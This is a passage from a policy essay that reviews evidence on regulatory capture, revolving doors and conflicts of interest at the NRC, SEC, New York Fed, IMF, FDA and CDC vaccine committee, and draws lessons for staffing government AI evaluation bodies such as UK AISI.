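Many American supporters of nuclear power think the NRC's main fault is excessive caution. President Trump adopted this view in May 2025 in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order says that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, but that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. It criticises the NRC for trying to protect Americans from the most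 remote risks without properly weighing the downsides.

The numbers alone don't prove this, because orders for new reactors also depend on construction costs, electricity demand and the price of other fuels. But the charge closely resembles ideological capture, since it concerns a shared belief about danger, and the order includes a section on the NRC's "culture".

Its scientific target is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation adds to a person's risk of cancer in proportion to the dose, so a tenth of the dose brings a tenth of the added risk. If no dose is harmless, it makes sense to cut doses below the legal limit wherever the cost is reasonable. The NRC has required companies to do so for about 50 years, under a standard called "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA.

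The order says the model lacks a sound scientific basis and leads to irrational results, such as requiring plants to protect people from radiation below natural levels. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) puts the average American's annual dose at about 620 millirems, half of it natural, while the limit for a member of the public from a licensed operation is 100. But that limit covers only the dose the operation adds, and under the model that dose adds the same risk whatever the natural level is.

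Direct evidence about very small radiation doses is hard to get. David Brenner, who directs a radiation research centre at Columbia University, said in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that researchers are looking for a very small increase in a very common disease, since about 40 percent of Americans get cancer. If a dose raised lifetime risk from 40 to 40.1 percent, by a standard calculation a study would need about 3.8 million exposed people and as many unexposed people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the risk rose to 41 percent, about 38,000 people in each group would be enough.

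Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory made the critics' case in July 2025. According to Reason, their review found that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm from doses below 10,000 millirems received slowly, and that cells can repair damage from low doses. They recommended annual limits of 5,000 millirems for workers, the same as now, and 500 for the public. The evidence on cell repair counts against the model. The lack of significant results is much weaker evidence about the smallest doses, because most studies would miss a real harm of that size. The laboratory belongs to the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's promotional work, but that doesn't show whether the researchers' biology is right.

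The NRC had already answered similar arguments when it rejected three petitions against the model. Its *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021) relied heavily on outside experts. The National Academy of Sciences, the International Atomic Energy Agency and two specialist radiation-protection bodies, one American and one international, all supported the continued use of the model. The NRC added that it used the model as a cautious basis for rules while the science remained uncertain, not to calculate the actual risk from low doses.

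This defence distinguishes a scientific finding from a decision about how to act without one. A scientist can think that small doses of radiation are probably harmless and still want rules that assume otherwise. Mike Lewandowski, president of the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, said "We don't have scientific certainty" in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026).

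### What followed the order

The NRC kept the model and proposed to drop ALARA. In its July 2026 draft rule, it called the model the most appropriate basis for radiation protection and said that no alternative with enough scientific support is ready for use in regulation (Zhang 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). Even the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants more nuclear power, backed keeping the model despite concerns about other parts of the proposal, according to McGuire.

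The draft leaves the standard dose limits unchanged but allows higher doses case by case. Companies would no longer have to keep reducing doses below the limit. They could also reject further protection for workers as too expensive, and the draft gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable threshold. (A person-rem is one rem, or 1,000 millirems, received by one person.) At that threshold, shielding that cost $52,000 would be worth installing only if it spared workers a combined dose of at least 10 rem.

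Radiation specialists disagree about the change. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Texas Public Radio that ALARA was a fair idea but had pushed companies into ever stricter measures, because people disagree about what is "reasonable". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, said companies would lose an incentive to keep the practices that protect workers and the public. The NRC expects the whole proposal to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, though it could not estimate every saving. That is a small sum for a national industry, so the radiation rules seem unlikely to be the main reason for the shortage of new reactors. Public comments closed at the end of August, and the rule could take effect early in 2027.

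The order also called for staff cuts at the NRC, although it allowed some functions, such as licensing new reactors, to grow. By May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell was telling Congress that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The rule in that article, which the NRC completed in October, lets companies reuse test data from Energy Department and Defense Department reactor projects when they apply for a commercial licence. The NRC says it will still review every application independently, but to do that well it needs people who can tell when data from a demonstration reactor do not apply to a commercial one.

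The NRC has also moved to narrow the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that dates from the 1950s. Under a rule published in November 2026, the panel would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and stop regularly reviewing the NRC's safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). It would also lose the right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The panel's chairman, Greg Halnon, said the rule reflected the panel's mission. Even so, the change would leave the NRC, which is losing senior staff, with less routine outside help in noticing its mistakes.

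### Past employers, weak knowledge and conflicting mandates

The Kemeny Commission's remark about the "old AEC promotional philosophy" is the clearest sign in these cases that staff's previous jobs did harm. It suggests that a new mandate takes years to change how people think. In Japan, a ban on hiring from utilities would have done little good, because the officials who gave way to the utilities were mostly career civil servants. They knew too little to challenge the companies, and they worked for a ministry that wanted nuclear power to grow. NISA might have been harder to capture if it had hired more engineers from the industry and given them secure careers, which is close to the bargain economists describe in their formal case for biased experts.

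The evidence from both countries is ambiguous. Japan's regulators had both weak knowledge and a conflicting mandate, and NAIIC's findings do not show which did more damage. In the US, the NRC kept a cautious model after a president had called the model unscientific, which could reflect either sound expertise or the culture he complained about.

The nuclear record gives at least as much reason to worry about the mandates of AI evaluation bodies as about their staff's former employers. The US body is meant to help American AI companies as well as test their models, and UK AISI belongs to a department that aims to grow the British technology sector. Executive Order 14300 similarly gives the NRC part of the AEC's old promotional role by directing it to facilitate nuclear power while ensuring safety.

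The comparison is limited because nuclear regulators have more power than AI evaluation bodies. A nuclear regulator licenses plants, so a lenient decision can lead directly to an accident and a harsh one can cost a company years of income. An AI evaluation body only advises, so its errors do harm by misleading those who can act, such as ministers or the company being evaluated. Companies also have less reason to fight an advisory body.

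The NRC can also inspect a plant without the owner's consent. NISA depended on the utilities because it knew too little, but an AI body with excellent staff could still depend on the laboratories because it needs them to keep providing their models.

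## What do financial regulators show about staff who come from, or leave for, the industry?

The nuclear inquiries judged whole agencies, so they reveal little about how an official's previous or next job affects that person's decisions. Financial regulation offers better evidence because economists have followed thousands of officials as they moved between American regulators and the private sector. One study even matched lawyers' later careers with the cases they had worked on in office. Most of this research concerns people who leave for industry, though, and far fewer studies examine where officials come from, which is the main issue in the AI dispute.

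### Two predictions about officials who leave

Suppose a government lawyer hopes to earn much more at a private firm. According to the "rent-seeking" hypothesis, she will go easy on companies, either to please a future employer or because she spends her time making contacts instead of building cases. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, by contrast, she will enforce the rules harder to gain and demonstrate skill, because private firms want someone who knows the rules and is good at the work.

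deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested the two predictions at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They took 284 civil cases about false company accounts from 1990 to 2007 and traced the careers of the 336 SEC lawyers who worked on them. By the end of the study, 58 percent of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 31 percent had left for private law firms and 11 percent had gone elsewhere. Because 93 percent of the cases settled, winning was a poor measure of toughness. The researchers instead looked at how much the SEC collected in damages, whether it referred the case for criminal proceedings, and whether it charged the company's chief executive personally.

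Lawyers who left for law firms differed little from the others. They collected more in cases that involved damages, but their cases were no more likely to lead to criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive.

The clearer result was that SEC lawyers had tougher enforcement outcomes if they later joined law firms that often defended clients against the agency. The researchers counted how often each firm had done so, since firms that do this most have the most use for a former SEC lawyer's skill or contacts. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on this measure was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

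This pattern fits the human capital hypothesis, but it could also arise because the best lawyers win more cases and get the best job offers. It held when deHaan and colleagues controlled for experience, an elite legal education and each lawyer's estimated chance of leaving. They also point out that the SEC gets tougher enforcement under either explanation. Which explanation is right still matters to anyone considering a ban on the revolving door, because a ban would reduce effort only if lawyers had been working harder in the hope of a job.

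There were exceptions. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those based in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, were less likely to have cases that led to criminal proceedings. Clients of law firms with many former SEC lawyers paid lower damages. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC charged fewer chief executives, but this difference disappeared in a comparison of 15 lawyers' final cases with their own earlier ones. With so many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance, so none of these exceptions is strong evidence by itself.

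The study's biggest gap is investigations that the SEC dropped. The SEC does not name the companies involved, so the data would not show a lawyer quietly letting one off. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this in heavily publicised cases, which the SEC could hardly avoid bringing, and found none. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight praised the study in the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C*, but said his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. An AI evaluation body's closest equivalent to deciding whether to pursue a case is deciding what to test.

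SEC lawyers also have a wider choice of employers than AI testers. They go to law firms rather than to the companies they prosecuted, and nobody in the sample joined a firm they had litigated against. An AI tester who wants to work at a frontier laboratory has only a few to choose from, and has probably tested models from some of them.

Credit-rating analysts are a closer match for AI testers. According to deHaan and colleagues, Cornaggia and colleagues found in 2013 that analysts who took jobs at companies they had rated tended to be tough raters, except in their last year before leaving. If AI testers behave the same way, the risk is greatest when they are already negotiating a new job.

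Money does not fully explain where SEC lawyers go when they leave. Some law firms sue companies on behalf of shareholders, which takes much the same skills as working for the SEC. By one estimate in a ProMarket article, a leading firm of this kind earns at least as much per lawyer as the top defence firms. Yet the article found that the door between these firms and the SEC "does not revolve". Professional networks or status may steer SEC lawyers towards defence firms, which would fit Kwak's account of cultural capture.

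### Career flows and the firms that hire

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses online CVs to follow the careers of American banking regulators. According to the economist John Cochrane (2014), the data cover more than 35,000 people, about 10 percent of whom moved between regulation and industry, in either direction, in a given year.

Lucca and colleagues found that more people both joined and left regulation during periods of intense enforcement, with arrivals outnumbering departures. They concluded that this pattern fit "regulatory schooling", in which officials acquire knowledge of the rules that private employers will pay for, rather than a "quid pro quo". If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, regulators should find it harder to leave when enforcement is strict.

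The evidence is indirect, because CVs do not show how a regulator treated a particular bank. People who post their CVs online may also change jobs more often than their colleagues. A bank that faces a strict regulator has reason to pay former regulators for their contacts as well as their knowledge. The study does show that agencies had trouble keeping staff. Regulators' careers in government got shorter over time, especially among the better educated.

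In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied 994 listed financial firms, 31 percent of which had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a regulator, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. The number of such executives per firm rose by 24 percent between 2001 and 2015. When a firm announced that it had hired one, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry.

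In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, measures of the firm's risk fell and its risk-management activity increased. The effect was strongest for hires from agencies that directly monitor financial risk, which suggests that firms hired them for their expertise. But a firm that had already decided to take fewer risks might hire a former regulator as part of that plan, and investors might welcome the same person for their connections. The results also don't show how these people had behaved in office.

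More recently, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who move between government and the private sector issue more enforcement actions than those who do not, and oversee more rules and more complex ones. The researchers take this as evidence against capture, and think these officials are building up competence and a reputation for later use. That may be right, but an official who expects to sell their knowledge of the rules also benefits if the rules are complicated, so more activity is not always a sign of better regulation.

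### What happens when the door is harder to use

Some US federal officials have apparently accepted lower pay to avoid limits on the jobs they can take after leaving government. Some of these limits apply only to employees whose base salary exceeds a threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examines payroll data on 22 million federal employees and finds a significant cluster just below that threshold, mainly in agencies with broad regulatory powers. If no one were trying to avoid the limits, the number of employees should change smoothly around that salary.

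That shows that officials value the option of leaving, which both hypotheses assume. The researchers had to go beyond the salary data to estimate how this option affects regulation. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a business school summary, reports their estimate that removing every restriction would increase leniency by almost 3 percent and cut companies' compliance costs by about $340 million a year. Removing the restrictions would increase the public sector's labour supply by only 0.07 percent, while tightening them would reduce it by 0.14 percent.

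On these figures, restrictions make regulation slightly stricter and barely reduce government recruitment. This is harder to reconcile with the human capital hypothesis than the SEC results are. But an average across the federal workforce could hide the loss of a small group with unusually good outside offers. Losing 0.14 percent of all possible applicants would matter little to UK AISI unless they included most of the people able to lead its safeguards team.

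Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on staff who leave the SEC inconclusive. Zheng, in *The revolving door*, describes a growing literature that finds either more aggressive regulation or no conclusive evidence of capture. An AI tester's plan to join a laboratory is therefore a reason to check that person's work, but weak evidence that the work is too lenient.

### Staff who arrive from industry

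A former industry employee might sympathise with old colleagues or know where they hide problems. deHaan and colleagues tested this too, but could find earlier employers for only 195 of their 666 lawyer-case pairings. In 141 of those, the lawyer had come to the SEC from a private law firm. These lawyers' results did not differ systematically from those of lawyers with other backgrounds, even when the earlier employer often defended clients against the SEC.

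That is mildly reassuring, though such a small sample could miss a moderate difference. Defence lawyers have also usually represented many companies, whereas someone from an AI laboratory may have worked for only one and still own its shares.

Older research on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, found that commissioners with industry experience were more supportive of the industry's interests. As deHaan and colleagues note, the economist Dal Bó objected that the effect of the earlier job was hard to separate from that of party affiliation. The same problem arises with AI evaluation bodies. A former laboratory researcher who takes seriously the risk of losing control of AI may have formed that view at the laboratory, or may have gone to work there because she already held it.

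The New York Federal Reserve, which supervises some of America's largest banks, was expanding its supervision group by about 18 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, and almost all the new staff arrived in 2009. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) noted that many of them brought valuable industry experience but could take time to develop a supervisor's perspective, and it treated the unusually large intake as an operational risk. On that view, a regulator can absorb people from industry if it has enough experienced staff to train them. The UK taskforce started with almost nobody who could teach newcomers to think like public testers.

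### The Beim report on the New York Federal Reserve

A regulator's established culture can also be the problem. In late spring 2009, Bill Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study systemic risk (Beim 2014, Senate testimony). Beim's report also reviewed how the New York Fed had worked before the crisis.

Beim described a culture so averse to risk that it could not respond quickly to new problems. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a number of people believed that supervisors' "excessive deference to banks" had made them less aggressive in looking for problems and less forceful in following them up. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote. He said that senior officers asked him, without giving a reason, to take it out, and that he refused.

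Three weeks is a short time to arrange a future job at a bank, so the remark fits deference better than bribery. But it is one person's impression, and Beim collected his evidence after the crisis, when it was already clear that the supervisors had missed something. He also did not show that the staff had no interest in working for banks later.

Beim recommended recruiting expert examiners who would speak up, and encouraging them to do so. In *Senate Hearing 113-570* five years later, a U.S. senator complained of reports that the New York Fed had returned to "business as usual". Former employees had described troubling behaviour in its examination teams. Hiring outspoken people evidently does not help much if their managers can ignore them.

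### Groupthink at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) resembles an AI evaluation body in that part of its job is to look for economic dangers and warn its member countries, but it generally has to rely on persuasion when it warns a rich country. It gave few clear warnings in the years before 2008. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's own Independent Evaluation Office, investigated why.

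The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found "groupthink" among the IMF's staff, the tendency of similar people in a close group to leave their basic assumptions unchallenged. It described the staff as "a cohesive group of macroeconomists". Most believed that market discipline and self-regulation would prevent serious trouble in financial institutions, and that crises were unlikely in advanced economies. Their favoured model for policy discussions included money and asset markets in only the most basic way.

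Iceland was an extreme example of this. Its banking sector grew from about 100 percent of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent, yet in 2007 the IMF's staff called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". They noted the size of the banks but did not treat it as an urgent weakness. A member of the IMF's board said Iceland was in effect operating as a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. The comment had no effect on the IMF's monitoring, and Iceland's banking system collapsed in 2008.

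The evaluators did not think missing data was a main cause, because the staff had ignored or misread much of the data they had, such as figures on debt and the growth of credit. The staff had also warned about some emerging economies despite having less data on them. In 2009, the IMF began including advanced economies in its regular check for vulnerable countries. Its staff found that, with data available in 2006, the new method would have rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risks. The evaluators acknowledge that the staff designed this method with hindsight.

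The evaluators also suggested that the IMF had suffered "intellectual capture". Its economists were sometimes in awe of the central banks and finance ministries of rich countries, which had better data and many skilled economists. A small government testing team could feel the same way about a laboratory that knows far more about its own model.

The IMF's economists believed that the financial system was sound without being paid to, but they had a career interest in agreeing with one another. Several senior staff said that strongly contrary views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for holding the usual view when it proved wrong. IMF reports also rarely referred to outside analysts who had pointed to the growing risks.

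The shared belief at the IMF was too relaxed, whereas critics of the AI safety movement think its members are too alarmed. But the IMF's economists also feared a disaster, and repeatedly warned that trade and borrowing imbalances between countries could cause the dollar to fall sharply and start a global recession. The evaluators thought that concentrating on this danger may have led staff to overlook evidence of others. An AI body whose staff all expect the same catastrophe could also overlook other dangers, even if that catastrophe is a real possibility.

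The evaluators recommended that the IMF encourage candour, consider dissenting views and change the incentives that discouraged staff from challenging powerful members. They also wanted economists and financial specialists to work more closely together. In their response (IMF 2011), the staff pointed to new research on how finance affects the wider economy and to mandatory checks on important financial centres. They conceded that it would be harder to make sure this work consistently led to frank discussion.

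A different mix of economists could have achieved only so much, because much of the profession shared the IMF's blind spot. The IMF already employed financial specialists, but its macroeconomists undervalued their skills, and teams visiting the main financial centres did not always include the most experienced of them. Reviewers from other departments often commented too late to change a report.

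By the same reasoning, the UK taskforce's outside partners in biology and cybersecurity could protect it against groupthink only if they could change a test before it ran.

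## What do public-health agencies show about experts with conflicts of interest?

Medicine offers more direct evidence than financial regulation, where researchers mostly had to guess at officials' loyalties from their careers. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declare their financial ties to companies and then vote on those companies' drugs, so researchers can compare the votes of advisers with and without ties.

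### Why the agencies use advisers with ties to manufacturers

The FDA decides whether drugs, vaccines and medical devices may go on sale in the United States, and it often consults committees of outside experts first. It can ignore their advice, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, found that it followed the committees in most cases. When they disagreed, the FDA favoured approval more often than the committees did.

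Drug companies fund many trials of new medicines, so a cancer specialist who has run several trials has probably taken a company's money, at least for research. *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest* (Williams, 2009), a briefing for Congress, notes that the most expert people in a field are often involved in the activities the FDA wants advice on.

A federal criminal law bars government employees, including FDA advisers, from taking part in matters that affect their financial interests. The official who appointed an adviser can grant a waiver if the interest is too small to affect the adviser's integrity, or if the need for the adviser outweighs the conflict. In 2007 Congress required the FDA to publish its waivers and, each year until 2012, to reduce the proportion of advisers who received them. Industry representatives on the FDA's advisory committees are exempt from the law because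 their job is to speak for the industry.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends vaccine policy to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), relies on recusal. Members declare their interests at the start of each meeting and again before each vote. According to the CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*, a member with a tie to a vaccine must stay out of the discussion and the vote on it. The member also may not vote on directly competing vaccines or the manufacturer's other products. Recusal deprives the committee of the member's knowledge on the topic the member may know best, whereas a waiver lets the member take part despite some risk of bias.

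### Financial ties and votes

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug committees held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings. Participants recused themselves in only about 1 percent of all appearances.

To find out whether these ties affected votes, the researchers compared people with and without conflicts at the same meeting. They excluded unanimous votes, which can't show a difference between the two groups, and this left only 23 meetings. Advisers with a conflict of any kind were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). At that ratio, if 60 percent of advisers without conflicts supported a drug, about 66 percent of those with conflicts would.

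Advisers with ties to a drug's manufacturer appeared less likely to support it, but that estimate comes from only 11 meetings and is too imprecise to mean much. Advisers with ties to a competing company were 1.20 times as likely to support the drug, even though they had no obvious reason to help a rival. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may indicate a favourable attitude to the industry. If so, an adviser who sold their shares before the meeting might still vote the same way.

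Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed the result at any of them. Excluding them can matter in a close vote, though. At a 2005 meeting outside the sample, which considered three painkillers, advisers who had taken consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for advisers without conflicts. Without the paid consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

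A much larger study, Pham-Kanter (2014), *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 advisers cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Advisers whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with advisers who had no ties. If an adviser without ties had a 50 percent chance of supporting the company, an adviser with ties only to that company would have a chance of about 60 percent. Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds of advisers without ties, a difference that was not statistically significant.

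The type of tie mattered even more. Advisers who sat on an advisory board only for the applicant company had almost five times the odds of voting in its favour, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50 to 83 percent. Advisers who owned part of the company or gave paid talks for it were also more likely to vote in its favour, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016). But advisers who had received honoraria from both the company and its competitors were less likely to support it than advisers with no ties.

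Pham-Kanter offered two explanations in an interview with Relias Media. One is that someone paid by several companies depends less on any one of them. The other is that people whom several companies want to hire may already be more expert or more sceptical, in which case adding ties would not make anyone less biased. She also worried that advisers tied to only one company might seek ties to others just to look impartial.

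Her results suggest that an AI evaluation body should worry more about a tester who holds shares in one laboratory than about one who has done small jobs for several. Simply counting each tester's ties would wrongly rank the second tester as the greater concern.

### Separating bias from skill

Experts with industry ties may also know more. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, found that FDA advisers with such ties published more and won more government research grants than other advisers. Kyle and Camara then used a statistical model of voting to estimate each adviser's skill and bias separately. In the model, advisers with ties tended to be more skilled and more inclined to vote for a drug, but removing the ties would change the estimated chance of a favourable vote only slightly.

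The direction of the bias depends on how a conflict of interest is defined. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Riskind (2019) found that FDA advisers with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the agency's narrow definition, but significantly less likely under a broader one. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on advisers' votes mixed.

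The review found a much stronger pattern among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Those with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of testifying favourably as those without. The FDA chooses and screens its advisers, but public speakers volunteer, or a company brings them. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances of a sponsor flying a speaker to a meeting.

### Patients who want the drug

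Some of these speakers represent patients, who care about the outcome for reasons other than money. People with a serious disease may want a drug approved quickly even if the evidence for it is weak, and its manufacturer wants that too. A company can therefore fund a patient group that already agrees with it. Lurie and colleagues found at least 32 cases in which groups that appeared to represent patients had received funding from a company that the meeting could affect. These groups might have given the same testimony without the money.

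Patients also have a formal role, since FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative alongside the scientists. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, say that the FDA has paid less attention to these members' possible conflicts, which can arise when their organisations take money from drug companies. (Kanter is the researcher who earlier published as Pham-Kanter.)

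AI safety researchers who accept grants from a donor whose fears they share are in a similar position. If they disclose the grants, the public learns about the money but not whether it shaped their opinions, and banning such grants would not change those opinions.

### Where FDA reviewers go next

FDA staff review the evidence on each drug, and some later work for the companies. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, identified 55 staff members who had reviewed successful applications for cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*, reports that 27 were still at the agency when Bien and Prasad checked in late 2015 and early 2016. At least 15 (27 percent) had gone to work or consult for the industry. The number may be higher, because Bien and Prasad could not find where eight of the 55 were working.

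The study cannot show whether the people who left had been lenient. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reports that Bien and Prasad had wanted to include rejected drugs too, but the FDA keeps those documents secret. The Scientist's *Q&A* notes that they found no impropriety. Prasad wondered whether reviewers who hope for an industry job give companies the benefit of the doubt. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, replied that so many people examine each important decision that one reviewer could hardly do anything improper unnoticed. He added that former staff help companies submit complete applications. All of this is compatible with both main accounts of the revolving door, favours and skill.

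The European Medicines Agency reviews departing employees' new jobs case by case. For two years after leaving, they must tell the agency about any new job, and its director can forbid work related to what they did in their last three years there. A similar rule could suit UK AISI better than a general ban, since it would stop testers from moving straight to the team whose model they had just examined, without barring them from the rest of the field.

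### Did stricter rules leave seats empty?

Lurie and colleagues thought the FDA could find enough advisers without conflicts if it tried. Seven of the 16 committees in their study had kept the rate of conflicts at or below 20 percent. But according to Williams, the FDA's consultants found that it was hard to assemble highly qualified people without conflicts, and that advisers with waivers appeared significantly more qualified than those without. The FDA grants many waivers because it needs someone's expertise, which weakens the second finding.

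Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts* reports that recruitment became harder after Congress tightened the conflict-of-interest rules in 2007. Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* reports that the share of empty seats reached 24 percent in the 2012 fiscal year. Congress then removed the limits on waivers.

Removing the limits did not solve the problem. The FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures* shows that the vacancy rate rose from 21 to 28 percent in one year, more than a decade after the limits had gone. Of the 762 people the FDA contacted about serving at meetings that year, 49 did not serve because of potential conflicts and 264 did not serve for other reasons. These figures suggest that conflict rules now explain only a small part of the shortage, although they leave out anyone who never applied because of the disclosure forms or the limits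 on outside income.

The rules may have done more harm in the seats the FDA managed to fill than in those it left empty. Cooper and Riskind found that advisers' average expertise dropped sharply after a law effectively excluded people with conflicts, and that votes for approval went up, presumably the opposite of what the law's supporters had expected. Similarly, a government that turned away everyone with laboratory experience from AI testing would lose skill at elicitation, and might end up with milder findings about the laboratories' products.

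### The removal of the vaccine advisers

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime vaccine critic, removed all 17 members of ACIP, a federal vaccine advisory committee. According to AJMC's *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees at Historic Lows*, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he did so to restore public trust in vaccine policy. He had already called the committee "plagued" with conflicts of interest and said that 97 percent of its members had them.

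The 97 percent figure came from a 2000 congressional report about a single vaccine. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) checked the disclosures for 99 ACIP meetings between 2000 and 2024. The average share of members reporting a conflict fell from 43 percent to 5 percent over that period. From 2016 onwards it averaged 6.2 percent, or less than one person per meeting. Most of these conflicts involved research funding. Fewer than 1 percent of members reported ties that brought them personal income, such as consulting fees or shares.

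The figures depend on what members chose to declare, but Kanter told the USC Schaeffer Center that they may be too high, because some members listed ties that the government does not count as conflicts. Lurie is unlikely to excuse conflicted advisers, since he argued in 2006 that the FDA should exclude those with large conflicts. He said Kennedy was right that conflicts matter but wrong that they were common on these committees.

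Only one of the 17 members Kennedy removed had declared a potential conflict, according to Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted*. She was a specialist in children's infectious diseases who had run vaccine trials, and she had recused herself from decisions on vaccines related to her research. The existing rules had therefore dealt with the one declared conflict, and declared conflicts cannot explain why Kennedy removed the other 16.

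Some of Kennedy's supporters defend the removals on different grounds. Siri argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the old members cared about promoting vaccines and had little regard for their safety. He thinks the committee became more balanced because, although some of the new members were just as uncritical, others took both safety and effectiveness seriously. He objects to the old members' beliefs, so his complaint would apply equally to an adviser who had never taken money from a manufacturer.

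The new committee voted to weaken recommendations for vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B and for broad COVID-19 vaccination. A group of senators wrote to Kennedy that the committee had based its recommendations on "pseudoscience", according to Fierce Pharma's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'*.

Recusal deals with the conflict created by a member's research grant, and a successor without the grant might well vote the same way on everything else. Recusal doesn't help if the problem is the member's general view of vaccines, because that view affects every vote. The only remedy then is to appoint people who think differently. An elected government may have good reasons to do that, but it has to defend the new advisers' views and qualifications rather than just point to the old advisers' finances.

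If a minister dismissed AI testers for owning shares in laboratories, testers without shares should keep their jobs and new hires should meet the same rule. If the minister instead dismissed everyone with a background in AI safety and hired people who owned shares, the complaint about conflicts would have been a pretext for changing the staff's beliefs.

Governments sometimes replace their advisers openly. *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, by Malone and Malone, gives the example of the Environmental Protection Agency. In 2021, the agency's head under President Biden removed the members of two scientific committees and appointed new ones. Advisers from the first Trump administration sued, claiming that the new committees were not fairly balanced, but a federal court rejected their claims. In 2025 the second Trump administration removed Biden's choices. Robert Malone has an interest in the comparison,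 since Kennedy appointed him to ACIP, but the example still shows that replacing a whole committee is neither new nor always illegal.

### What the courts have made of it

The American Academy of Pediatrics and six other medical groups challenged Kennedy's changes. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, ruled that Kennedy had broken the law requiring federal advisory committees to be balanced, and that he had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 of the appointments, set aside the new committee's votes and halted a cut in the number of vaccines the CDC routinely recommends for children. Siri says the government's lawyers submitted no evidence of the new members' qualifications. If so, the ruling is a less reliable guide to how qualified they were.

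The government appealed only against the block on the appointments, and at a hearing on 6 October the appeal judges seemed doubtful about that block. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that the chief judge, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained what authorised him to block the appointees. According to Malone and Malone, in *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, another judge asked whether the paediatricians would still have been harmed if Kennedy's committee had adopted exactly the recommendation they wanted. Their lawyer said yes, because the committee would still have been unbalanced.

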